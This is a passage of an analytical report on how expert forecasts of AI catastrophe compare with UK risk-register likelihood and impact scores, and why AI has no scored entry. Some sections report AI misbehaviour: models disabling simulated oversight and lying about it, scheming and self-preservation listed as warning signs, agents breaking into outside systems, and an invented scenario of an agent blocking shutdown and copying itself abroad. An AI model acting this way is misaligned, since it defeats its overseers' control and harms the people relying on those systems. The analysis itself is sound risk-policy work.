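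The summit survey raised a similar issue. A critic complained that the organisers had encouraged attendees to read memos arguing that people might use AI to seize power, and had then asked them what to prioritise. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. The dispute was mainly about spending priorities. The memos are less likely to have changed the risk estimates, since most attendees had thought about the risk for years.

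### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of wording came from an experiment on the public during the tournament project. When the organisers asked for the percentage chance that humans would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. They gave another group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median was about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

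The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment doesn't show which change lowered the answers. The percentage format may have raised estimates, because people who rarely think about small probabilities may treat 1% as the smallest number available, and one in a million is awkward to write as a percentage. But the lightning figure may have worked as an anchor, leading people to compare extinction with an extremely rare event, so we can't conclude that every estimate in percentages is far too high.

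The public's lower answer, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes combined, is not obviously better either. The rate Willis and colleagues gave for large asteroid or comet impacts implies about a 1 in 130,000 chance of one before 2100, which is more than 100 times higher. Such an impact might not kill everyone, but the public's figure also has to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other cause. Members of the public probably had no settled probability in mind and based their answers on whatever the question offered.

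AI researchers work with probabilities, so they may not react as strongly. As of October 2025, Grace knew of no other study that had observed the effect. She argued that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers in her own surveys may stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

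That possibility hardly affects the researchers' median. In the fourth round, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. Even if all of them had meant one in a million, the median would still be 10%, because their answers were already below it. To bring the median down to the level of the public's second answer, asking for odds would have to change the answers of people who wrote 10%, 25% or 50%, and it is much harder to see those figures as meaning almost zero.

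## Putting ratings and forecasts on the same scale

Even a fully trusted forecast needs adjusting before it can go on the British risk matrix. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe over 78 years, while British officials rate accidents over five years. They also use very different severity thresholds. Adjusting for time makes AI look much less urgent, while adjusting for severity has the opposite effect.

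### Converting one forecast

The first job is to find the five-year chance that would build up to 12% by 2100.

The simplest assumption is that the danger is the same every year, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The calculation uses the chance that nothing happens, because those chances multiply from one year to the next. If *P* is the probability over the whole period and *T* is the number of years,

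five-year risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(5/*T*).

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar. If "by 2100" means the end of that year, *T* is 78. The chance of getting through the whole period without an AI catastrophe is 0.88. Raising that to the power 5/78 gives 0.9918, so the chance of a catastrophe in any five years is about 0.8%, a score of 2 on the British scale.

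A quicker method is to divide 12% by 78 and multiply by five, which gives 0.77%. This shortcut is accurate only for small probabilities. A 90% chance over ten years converts to 68% over five years, but the shortcut gives 45%.

The 0.8% also depends on assuming that the experts' median can be treated as one person's belief, that a worldwide catastrophe would be a British emergency, and that the event would be an accident. The second assumption seems safe when a tenth of humanity dies. If officials classed the event as malicious, perhaps because someone had used AI to kill deliberately, they would assess it over two years. The figure would then fall to about 0.33%, which still scores 2.

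The British bands are not yearly chances, but readers could easily mistake them for that, since people often quote risks per year. A reader who did so would score the experts' 12% as a 1, because it works out at 0.16% a year.

### The years a register does not cover

The experts expected the yearly risk to be higher after 2030. They gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, while a constant yearly risk would give about 1.3% over the same eight years. Those years make up a tenth of the forecast period but hold only about 3% of the experts' total risk and 0.5% of the superforecasters'. An official who agreed with either group but looked only a few years ahead would have left almost all of the danger out of the assessment.

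The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 can be used to calculate a separate five-year risk for each part of the century. For example, the experts' figures imply a 99.65% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe and a 95% chance of reaching the end of 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives a 95.3% chance of getting through the 20 years in between. Those years contain four five-year periods, so the chance of getting through one of them is the fourth root of 95.3%, or 98.8%, which leaves a risk of about 1.2%.

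The table repeats this calculation for the tournament and for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, using the panel's answers that assume no particular pace of AI progress.

| Average risk of an AI catastrophe per five years | Survey date to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.006% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
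| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.15% |

The 2022 experts expected more than half of the century's risk to come after 2050, partly because that period is so long, but the risk they estimated per five years was highest between 2031 and 2050. Officials who shared their view in 2022 would have put an AI catastrophe on the boundary between scores 1 and 2, and officials who still held that view in 2035 would give the catastrophe a 3.

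The 2026 panel's experts spread the risk almost evenly over the century, placing 6% of it before 2030, in years that make up about 6% of the period. The argument that a register misses the danger because nearly all of it lies further ahead is therefore weaker now than it was in 2022. A five-year register still leaves out most of the century's risk, but the panel's answers give no reason to think the next five years are much safer than later ones.

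If AI progress is rapid, the next few years may be more dangerous than average. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and 10% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A tenth of the risk through 2100 therefore falls in about the first sixteenth of that period.

These comparisons are rough because the medians for the three dates may come from different people, people tend to round small probabilities, and the expert groups of 2022 and 2026 had different members.

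Assessments with a short horizon eventually cover later dangers as they get closer. The UK government now reassesses risks more regularly, so a danger in the 2040s should come into the assessment period by the late 2030s. But if a country needed ten years to prepare for an AI catastrophe, planners relying on a five-year register would learn of the danger about five years too late.

### Placing the forecasts in the British bands

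Four of the forecasts for 2030 span most of the range of opinion in the tournament and the panel. The 2022 forecasts covered about eight years and the 2026 forecasts about four and a half, so the scores in the table are based on each forecast's five-year equivalent.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | Original figure | Over five years | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.006% | 1 |
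| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 0.09% | 1 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 0.21% | 2 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 1.1% | 3 |

Three of the four forecasts fall in the lowest two bands. The fourth is barely in the next band and applies only if AI progress is rapid. The panel's forecast with no assumption about progress, 0.3%, also scores 2. Officials who gave a global AI catastrophe a likelihood of 1 or 2 would agree with most of these forecasters. A critic who called that score complacent would also have to explain why the tournament's experts were complacent.

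The exact scores matter less than they seem to, because a tiny difference in a forecast can change its score. The 2022 experts' figure of 0.21% scores 2, but 0.19% would score 1, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Samotsvety's forecast of the chance that AI kills a million people in a single year within ten years is a clearer example. The group's unrounded figure, 9.7%, converts to 4.97% over five years, which scores 3, while the 10% it published converts to 5.1%, which scores 4.

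Some estimates still score above the lowest two bands after conversion. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which converts to more than 5% over five years, a score of at least 4. The 2026 survey of AI-safety leaders found a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, which converts to about 1.9% over five years, a score of 3.

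The 10% median from AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers can't be converted because the main question had no deadline. One version of the 2023 question asked about the next 100 years, and its 5% median converts to about 0.26%, a score of 2. So a typical AI researcher could agree with a low official rating, though a typical AI-safety leader probably could not.

The register includes dangers with a very low likelihood. In the UK government's 2025 edition, a civil nuclear accident and a release of radiation from a nuclear site overseas both have the highest impact score and a likelihood below 0.2%. Local planners use the same bands. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers one English county, gives both nuclear risks the same scores. An AI catastrophe with a likelihood score of 1 would have fitted on the matrix next to them.

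### A smaller disaster with a higher score

Officials can give the same kind of danger a higher likelihood when they describe a milder version of it. In June 2026, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which looks ahead five years, as the register does for natural hazards. The agency put the chance of a pandemic caused by influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, as Le Net (2026) reported in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. A month later, the register gave its pandemic scenario a 5–25% chance.

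The two ratings are compatible because the register's scenario is a severe pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. A milder pandemic could count towards the agency's figure without matching that scenario.

The same thing happens with AI, but the difference is much larger. The panel's smaller disaster involves at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts' median forecasts were a 62% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if it does, it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives a 15.5% chance by 2031. The same calculation gives 17.5% for the superforecasters. Both figures fall in the 5–25% band, which scores 4, the same as the register's pandemic scenario and several of its cyber attacks. Taking "by 2031" to mean the start or the end of the year, and adjusting to exactly five years, changes the figures by at most about two percentage points and doesn't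 change the score.

Multiplying two medians is only an approximation, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have it for the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event at 90%, 62% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens, at 10%, 60% and 25%. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 15.5%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 9%, 37% and 7.5%, and the median of those is 9%. The real error could be larger or smaller, and we would need the individual answers to find out.

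A more serious problem is that the panel forecast an event anywhere in the world, while British officials look mainly at harm inside the UK. An AI failure that killed 60 people in another country would count for the forecasters and could score almost nothing in the register. The panel did not ask about Britain, so its chance of being affected has to be an assumption:

- For a score of 4, Britain would need about a one-in-three chance of suffering serious harm when such an event happens, since 5% is about a third of 15.5%.
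- For a score of 3, it would need a chance of at least 6.5%.
- For a score of 2, it would need a chance of at least 1.3%.

Britain produces roughly 3% of the world's economic output. If harm from AI fell on countries in proportion to their economies, the likelihood for Britain would be about 0.5%, a score of 2. But the panel thought the most likely causes were cyber attacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and either could affect many countries at once, as the CrowdStrike outage did in 2024. The chance that a fault like that would harm Britain could be well above one in three.

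The impact score is just as uncertain. If all the harm happened in Britain, 50 deaths would score 3 and $100 billion in losses would score 5. If the losses were spread around the world and Britain bore 3% of them, its share would be billions of pounds, which would score 4.

The forecast also combines routes to harm that officials would list separately, including infrastructure failures, cyber attacks, military systems and transport accidents. If infrastructure errors made up a third of the 15.5%, they would have only about a 5% chance worldwide, before narrowing the forecast to Britain. Officials may already count part of the danger elsewhere in the register, because the UK government says it monitors how AI affects the risks listed there, such as cyber attacks. If so, adding the whole 15.5% as a new AI entry would count some of the danger twice.

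Even so, this forecast is the most relevant to emergency planners, because it covers about the same period as the register and a level of harm that the register can score. It would support a likelihood score from 2 to 4, depending mainly on how exposed Britain is.

### Deaths beyond the top of the scale

The impact scale has the opposite problem to the likelihood scale. It makes an AI catastrophe look far less severe than it would be, because any scenario that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top fatality score in the 2025 register. The 2026 threshold appears to be the same.

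The forecasters define a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of the world's population. The same share of Britain's population of about 69 million would be 6.9 million people.

Death tolls on the scale rise about fivefold with each level, up to 1,000 deaths. If this pattern continued, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths and level 6 at 25,000. An event that killed 6.9 million people would be at level 10.

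The register's pandemic scenario would be at level 9. In the Cabinet Office's 2023 edition, half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die, which is about one in 40 of those who fall ill. By then officials had rewritten the scenario around a generic disease instead of a specific one and raised its likelihood, according to an extract from the classified assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.

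Multiplying a disaster's probability by the number of people it would kill gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average over many imagined versions of the same period. It isn't a prediction of how many people will die, since the most likely number of deaths from an AI catastrophe in the next five years is zero. It can be used to compare a likely disaster with a much worse but less likely one.

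| Scenario | Chance | British deaths if it happens | Expected British deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register's pandemic, bottom of its band | 5% | 840,000 | 42,000 |
| Register's pandemic, top of its band | 25% | 840,000 | 210,000 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 6.9 million | about 5,500 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, no assumption | 0.3% | 6.9 million | about 21,000 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, if progress is rapid | 1% | 6.9 million | 69,000 |

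Under the experts' forecast for slow progress, the pandemic causes eight to 38 times as many expected deaths as AI. Under their forecast for rapid progress, AI falls within the pandemic's range. Expected deaths would be equal if the chance of an AI catastrophe were about 0.6%, using the bottom of the pandemic band, or 3%, using the top. The panel's forecast with no assumption about the pace of progress is 0.3%, half the lower figure. A planner who cared only about expected deaths and accepted the median expert's forecast should therefore still put the pandemic first, though AI would be close enough to be considered alongside it.

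The matrix can rank dangers in the wrong order if the aim is to compare expected deaths. An emergency with a 10% chance of killing 1,500 people would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and its expected toll would be 150 deaths. On the slow-progress forecast, an AI catastrophe would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, but its expected toll would be about 37 times as high.

Several assumptions behind the table could be wrong. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might kill far more or far fewer than a tenth of the British population, and the expected toll would change in proportion. If Britain lost 1% instead of 10%, the expected toll would fall from 69,000 to 6,900.

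Using a death toll of exactly 10% probably makes the AI figures too low for any given probability, because the forecasters' definition also covers anything worse, including extinction. The 2022 experts gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, including a 0.02% chance of extinction. If extinction kills everyone in Britain and any other catastrophe kills a tenth of the population, the expected British toll rises by about half, from roughly 24,000 to 37,000.

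The pandemic figures may be too high, because the scenario assumes that neither government action nor changes in people's behaviour reduce the spread of the disease. In a real pandemic, the government's response would probably lower the death toll. Including milder pandemics would add some expected deaths to the pandemic total, but including AI disasters that killed fewer than a tenth of the population would also add some to the AI total.

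Planners also have good reason not to rank risks by expected deaths alone. Officials can check a pandemic estimate against past outbreaks, while the same experts' AI forecasts differ by a factor of more than 12 depending on what they assume about progress. A very large death toll can also dominate the result even when the probability is little more than a guess. A scenario with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in Britain has an expected toll of 69 deaths, and it would be easy to invent dozens of such scenarios. This is a reason to be suspicious of the smallest probabilities, but it applies less to estimates of 0.3% or 1%, which are similar to the likelihoods that officials already use for emergencies in the register.

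### How much of the gap remains

The 2022 experts' 12% would score 4 on the matrix without any adjustment for time period. Converting it to five years lowers the score to 2, and using the experts' own forecast for 2030 puts it on the boundary between 1 and 2. The difference in time periods therefore explains most of the apparent disagreement about likelihood between a cautious official and the typical expert in the tournament or the panel. The panel's superforecasters would score the catastrophe 1.

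The forecasters are still as far apart after the conversion. The 2022 experts' figure for 2030 remains 35 times as high as the superforecasters' when both are converted to any shorter period. The conversion also leaves a real disagreement with the AI-safety leaders and people such as Hubinger, whose estimates would score 3 or more.

Two things about the official ratings remain unexplained. First, the panel's forecasts imply about a one-in-six chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2031. Such a disaster could score as high as 4 for likelihood, but the register has no entry for one unless officials are counting it under cyber attacks and other risks. Second, a likelihood below 0.2% would explain placing an AI catastrophe low on the matrix but not leaving it out, because the register includes a nuclear accident with that likelihood.

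## Testing whether classification and evidence rules explain the gap

Low probability alone can't explain why AI has no entry in the British register. Officials may have left it out because they class it as a chronic risk, or because they want better evidence before they score a danger. We can check both explanations against how officials treat other hazards.

### What the chronic label explains

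Officials assess AI in the *Chronic risks analysis* and in the DSIT risk register that Jarvis described to Parliament, as we would expect if the label keeps AI off the matrix.

The label should also keep other chronic risks off the matrix, but officials regularly score the emergencies that those risks produce.

| Chronic risk | Related emergency with its own score |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Heatwaves; tidal, river and surface-water flooding |
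| Plant pests | Outbreak of *Xylella fastidiosa* |
| Changes in the nature of terrorism | Attacks in publicly accessible places |
| Changes in cyber security threats | Attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems |
| Impacts from the use and capability of AI | None of its own |

The chronic label therefore explains why the gradual spread of AI has no score, just as rising temperatures have none. It doesn't explain why officials score floods but not emergencies caused by AI systems. An AI system that escaped its operators and disabled hospital computers for a week would meet the UK government's definition of an acute risk.

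The American evidence also suggests that the acute or chronic label doesn't fully explain the gap. The RAND researchers didn't have to sort risks into acute and chronic lists, and they still declined to give a likelihood for AI.

### How a total disappears

The government counts AI as something that worsens other emergencies, such as cyber attacks, biological attacks and disinformation, instead of giving it a separate entry. This is reasonable for each entry, but AI's combined effect across entries can be large without changing any score.

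In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on global threats, uses a common formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI could raise all three by helping attackers, making systems more complex and leaving defenders less time to respond. If it raised each by a quarter, the risk would almost double, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95.

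We can apply this to the attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems in the register, which all score 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Suppose that without AI each had a 10% chance of happening within two years and would kill 120 people. Raising threat and vulnerability by a quarter each would increase the chance to 15.6%, and raising consequence by a quarter would increase the deaths to 150. The scores would stay the same, because a likelihood score of 4 covers 5% to 25% and an impact score of 3 covers 41 to 200 deaths.

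If the attacks are independent, however, the chance of at least one rises from 27% to 40%. An entry with a likelihood equal to that 13-point increase would score 4, the same as the pandemic scenario. The starting figures are invented, but the bands are wide enough that many other figures would give the same result.

Jarvis told MPs in March 2026 that policy makers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update, according to *National Security* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. Officials could therefore add up AI's contribution across the entries, although no such total appears in the public documents.

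Adding up AI's effects on existing risks would still miss a system that acts against its operators, because that isn't an increase in any of them. Whether the omission matters depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped and the dangers come mainly from fraud and premature use. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable, and the dangers come from people misusing it or relying on it too much. On the "autonomous power" view, current systems may lead to ones that escape human control.

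Officials who hold the "normal technology" view have good reason to spread AI across other entries, because people and institutions would still cause the harm. On the "autonomous power" view, no existing entry covers the worst danger. The government's classification therefore fits the "normal technology" view better, even if officials chose it only for administrative convenience. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the Federation's work, but the Federation takes both views seriously in its report.

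### Whether planners could use a loss-of-control scenario

Emergency planners need to know what would break, how badly and for how long. The Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather* describes the register's scenario as a solar storm about as large as the Carrington storm of 1859, lasting one to two weeks. Planners can work out from this that airlines might face weeks of disruption and that some areas could lose power, but they can't draw comparable conclusions from the phrase "loss of control".

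Researchers don't agree on what "loss of control" means. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the definitions for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Some writers apply the term only to systems more intelligent than people, while others require only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some treat the loss as permanent, and others allow for recovery. Usage in other industries doesn't settle the question either, since carmakers use the same phrase for a skid. A department asked to score "loss of control" could reasonably ask which definition to use.

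This is a good argument against scoring a vague phrase, but officials could choose a version. Stix and colleagues placed 12 published scenarios on a chart according to how much harm they would cause and how hard they would be to stop, and drew three categories from it:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that American agencies have used for national-level events.
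- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Deviations are too small to include in a register, and there is no point including extinction because nobody would be left to respond. Bounded loss of control is close to what officials mean by a reasonable worst-case scenario. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method, but if it happened gradually, the chronic list would be a sensible place for it.

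They also suggest describing any system by the setting it works in, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take. A department could use those headings to write a scenario like this one. An AI agent maintains servers for a group of hospitals and can create accounts and install software. After a faulty update, it blocks engineers who try to shut it down and copies itself to rented computers abroad. The hospitals cancel most appointments for ten days, and engineers need three weeks to remove the copies. This invented scenario is about as specific as the register's scenario of an attack on a water company. It also raises questions that a generic plan for a computer failure might miss, such as who can order a data centre to disconnect a customer and whether the agent can reach the hospitals' backups.

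Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to detect approaching threats. Their paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is titled *AI Loss of Control Risk* and lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. They report that all seven have already appeared in some form.

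Their warning scale runs from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control measures fail, causing large-scale harm. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and level 3 covers repeated incidents in real use with a consistent pattern. At level 4, incidents are widespread, several indicators appear together, or harm is measurable. The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems on their own would probably put the world at level 2 or higher.

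The scale records what people have observed, so level 3 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of reaching level 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but a sudden failure could skip the early levels. A department that used both frameworks would have a scenario and a way to monitor it, but would still have to estimate its likelihood.

The institute has also run two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident, which required some kind of scenario. DSIT has written scenarios too. The government can fairly say that a good scenario is hard to write or too sensitive to publish, but not that writing one is impossible.

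### What a demand for evidence explains

The other explanation is that officials and forecasters work under different rules. British officials are supposed to base a scenario on data, intelligence or precedent, while a tournament participant has to enter a number, however thin the evidence. One Samotsvety member gave a figure for AI even though their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%. A department with the same doubts could decide that it had no sound basis for an entry and publish nothing.

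If this is right, new entries should usually follow real events, and many of them do. Officials added an entry for digital resilience failure after the CrowdStrike outage, and one for an attack on water infrastructure after reports of cyber attacks on the water sector. They also revised the entry for a national power outage using lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

But officials don't always wait for an event. In 2026 they raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to the top level because further analysis showed worse effects on essential services than they had expected. They have also applied lessons from one rare hazard to another. In Parallel Parliament's *Solar Events* (2025), the minister Baroness Anderson says officials added severe space weather to the register in the 2012 edition "in light of lessons from the 2010 Iceland volcanic eruptions", though the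 National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) gives the date as 2011.

Ministers have said little about whether the evidence on AI is good enough. In February 2026 an MP asked how adequate the current risk modelling for advanced AI was. Narayan replied that the AI Security Institute's role included making the evaluation of AI risk "more scientifically rigorous and reliable", but didn't say whether the existing modelling was adequate. We'd expect this answer if officials thought the evidence wasn't ready, but ministers often avoid such questions for other reasons.

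### What the international report says about the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest government-backed review of that evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the UK, nominated members of its advisory panel. Part of the secretariat came from the AI Security Institute. The writers had full control of the content, so the report isn't a statement of any government's view. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't rank the risks.

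On loss of control, they focused on severe cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They wrote that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" and gave no probability of their own. Some experts think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions, all of which would have to be met:

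- AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The models tested couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed identity checks when trying to rent them.
- The systems would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, whether because someone told them to or because training had gone wrong. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.
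- People would have to give such systems enough access and permission to do damage, for example in a power grid or a financial network.

This list is hard to turn into a probability. If the chances of the three conditions were 50%, 20% and 50%, the result would be 5%, but if each were 10%, it would be 0.1%. These results are two bands apart on the British scale. The conditions also affect each other, because companies are more likely to give wide permissions to a more capable system. Multiplying the probabilities as if the conditions were independent could therefore make the result too low.

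Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they reviewed couldn't cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion doesn't reflect the 2026 break-ins. They also said there was too little evidence to tell how present abilities would develop into a loss of control. An official who wanted an agreed model before scoring the risk could cite them in support.

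The same official would also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its dangers arrives slowly. Governments may lock in ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues don't say which mistake is worse, but they note that managing a loss of control could require a lot of preparation.

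The argument for waiting for stronger evidence is weaker for a risk register than for regulation. Banning a technology on weak evidence could be very expensive. A register entry mainly commits a department to writing a scenario, checking its existing plans and looking for gaps, so a false alarm would cost much less.

Officials already spend money based on uncertain figures. They estimated that a severe solar storm would cost the economy around £9 billion, a figure the National Audit Office calls uncertain, and put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. At 5%, the expected loss is £450 million. The Met Office's space-weather centre had a budget of about £6.7 million in 2025–26, or £33.5 million over five years at that rate, so it would pay for itself by preventing about 7% of the damage. If the storm cost only £3 billion, the centre would have to prevent about 22%. Planners can use this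 calculation to see how far the estimates could be wrong before the spending stopped making sense, but they would need at least a rough probability to do the same for AI.

Adding AI to the register would not guarantee that the government prepares for it. More than a decade after space weather was added, the auditors found confusion over which department was responsible for what. Several departments had no specific plan, and some blamed competing priorities or a lack of resources. The government had held three discussion exercises in 2024 but no full simulation with local responders.

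### Whether officials hold AI to a stricter standard

The evidence for space weather is weaker than its place on the matrix suggests. Its official score of 4, a 5–25% chance in five years, implies a storm roughly once every 18 to 98 years. The largest storm on record, the Carrington storm, happened in 1859. One event in 167 years gives about a 3% chance in any five years, which would score 3. Officials can't have reached their rating by counting precedents alone, but it may still be right, because a single event is compatible with a wide range of rates and scientists can also extrapolate from smaller storms.

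They also had to estimate most of the impact without a precedent. The 1859 storm disrupted telegraphs, but a modern one could affect satellites, aircraft and power networks. The *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (2026), a technical report on the storm conditions that planners should assume, warns that system failures would probably set off cascades that are "fundamentally difficult to predict". The auditors found that the government doesn't understand well how errors in digital systems or short losses of satellite navigation would affect some sectors. Space weather still appeared on the matrix despite uncertainty about its knock-on effects, which is one of the reasons people give for not scoring AI.

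The entry for "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" is harder to explain with the evidence rule. The 2026 matrix gives it an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 1–5%. No state is known to have used a nuclear weapon through miscalculation, and no physical law governs how frightened leaders will behave. The RAND researchers thought the true probability of nuclear war was unknowable. British officials still scored a risk that depends on human judgement and has no direct precedent, which a sceptic says they can't do for AI.

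The best defence of treating an AI takeover differently from solar storms and nuclear weapons is that there are agreed models of how those two hazards cause harm. Physicists can measure a solar storm and calculate the electrical currents it would cause. Scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons, and analysts know which states have them and something about how those states would decide to use them. There is no agreed model for an AI takeover, because experts disagree about which abilities a system would need and whether any system will ever have them. To score a takeover, a department would first have to take a side in an unresolved scientific argument, whereas the main dispute about solar storms is how often they happen and how much damage they would do.

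This defence works well for a takeover but much less well for a smaller emergency. Officials can describe an AI agent that damages a hospital network and resists removal for three weeks without a theory of superintelligence. Engineers already understand how software failures spread, and the 2026 break-ins are at least partial precedents for an AI system acting outside its instructions. They are weaker evidence than a solar storm of known size, but officials scored nuclear miscalculation without any case of it. AI therefore seems to face a stricter standard for emergencies on this scale.

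The next edition will be a better test, because the incidents of 2026 should make a scored entry more likely if officials were waiting for evidence. If similar incidents continue and later editions still have no entry, a lack of precedent will be a much less convincing explanation.

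## Testing whether political caution explains the gap

The remaining explanation is political caution, which would mean that officials worry more about AI than they admit. We can test this by comparing what people in the same government say under different amounts of political pressure. Ministers have to defend a risk register. A technical adviser writing to the prime minister can speak more freely, and a former official answering an anonymous survey can speak more freely still.

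If political caution explains the gap, people should sound more worried when they are under less pressure. Two other explanations predict much the same thing. The people who choose to speak about AI may be the most worried ones. Formal documents also take a long time to write, so a speech in November may express more worry than a register from July because the evidence has changed. To separate these explanations, we need to compare different channels at about the same date, and the same person or body at different dates.

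### Britain before 2026

In October 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published three papers on AI before an international summit. They drew partly on intelligence assessments and covered loss of control over AI, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One, *Frontier AI*, has a disclaimer saying it is not a policy position, which gave its writers more freedom than people writing a risk register have.

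Officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, according to City A.M.'s *No10*. The register published the same year gave only slow harms as examples of what AI could do. The government was therefore more open about extreme outcomes where it faced less pressure, as we would expect if political caution were at work.

But City A.M. also reported that experts in the Government Office for Science thought such a threat "highly unlikely", because AI would have to outpace the measures against it and avoid being switched off. Anyone who agreed with them and followed the register's rule against highly unlikely scenarios would have left the threat out even without political caution.

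Better evidence of political pressure comes from February 2025, when the technology secretary said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In the same speech he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The first *Chronic risks analysis* came out five months later, so officials finishing its AI entry could tell which tone ministers preferred. However, Kyle also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control", so he changed how the government talked about AI more than what it studied.

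### The AI Security Institute's letter

The directors of the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within DSIT, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). At his request, the institute published the letter the next day, when he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister.

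The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors thought AI's capabilities might outgrow people's "ability to oversee and control them" if development continued on its present path, though they were "highly uncertain". They thought this could cause significant harm. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They saw "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

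The sentence Burnham quoted is heavily hedged and gives no probability or deadline, so someone who put the chance of a disaster at 1% could have signed it. It describes a trend rather than an emergency, and a department would have to write a scenario before scoring it. The letter therefore doesn't contradict the July register on likelihood. But it treats AI itself as something people may fail to control, while the register covers AI mostly as a tool for attackers.

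The same institute sounded much calmer a year earlier. In a December 2025 technical report, it described early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments and no spontaneous harmful behaviour in the models it tested. The length of cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was then doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. ITPro reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. The institute was part of the same department throughout, so new evidence is a simpler explanation for the change in tone than a sudden loss of caution.

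That evidence slightly weakens the idea that the register was merely slow, because the institute had measured the faster progress five months before the register came out. Departments may have settled their scenarios by then, or they may have read the measurements as a warning about cyber attacks, which would fit the new cyber entries they added in July.

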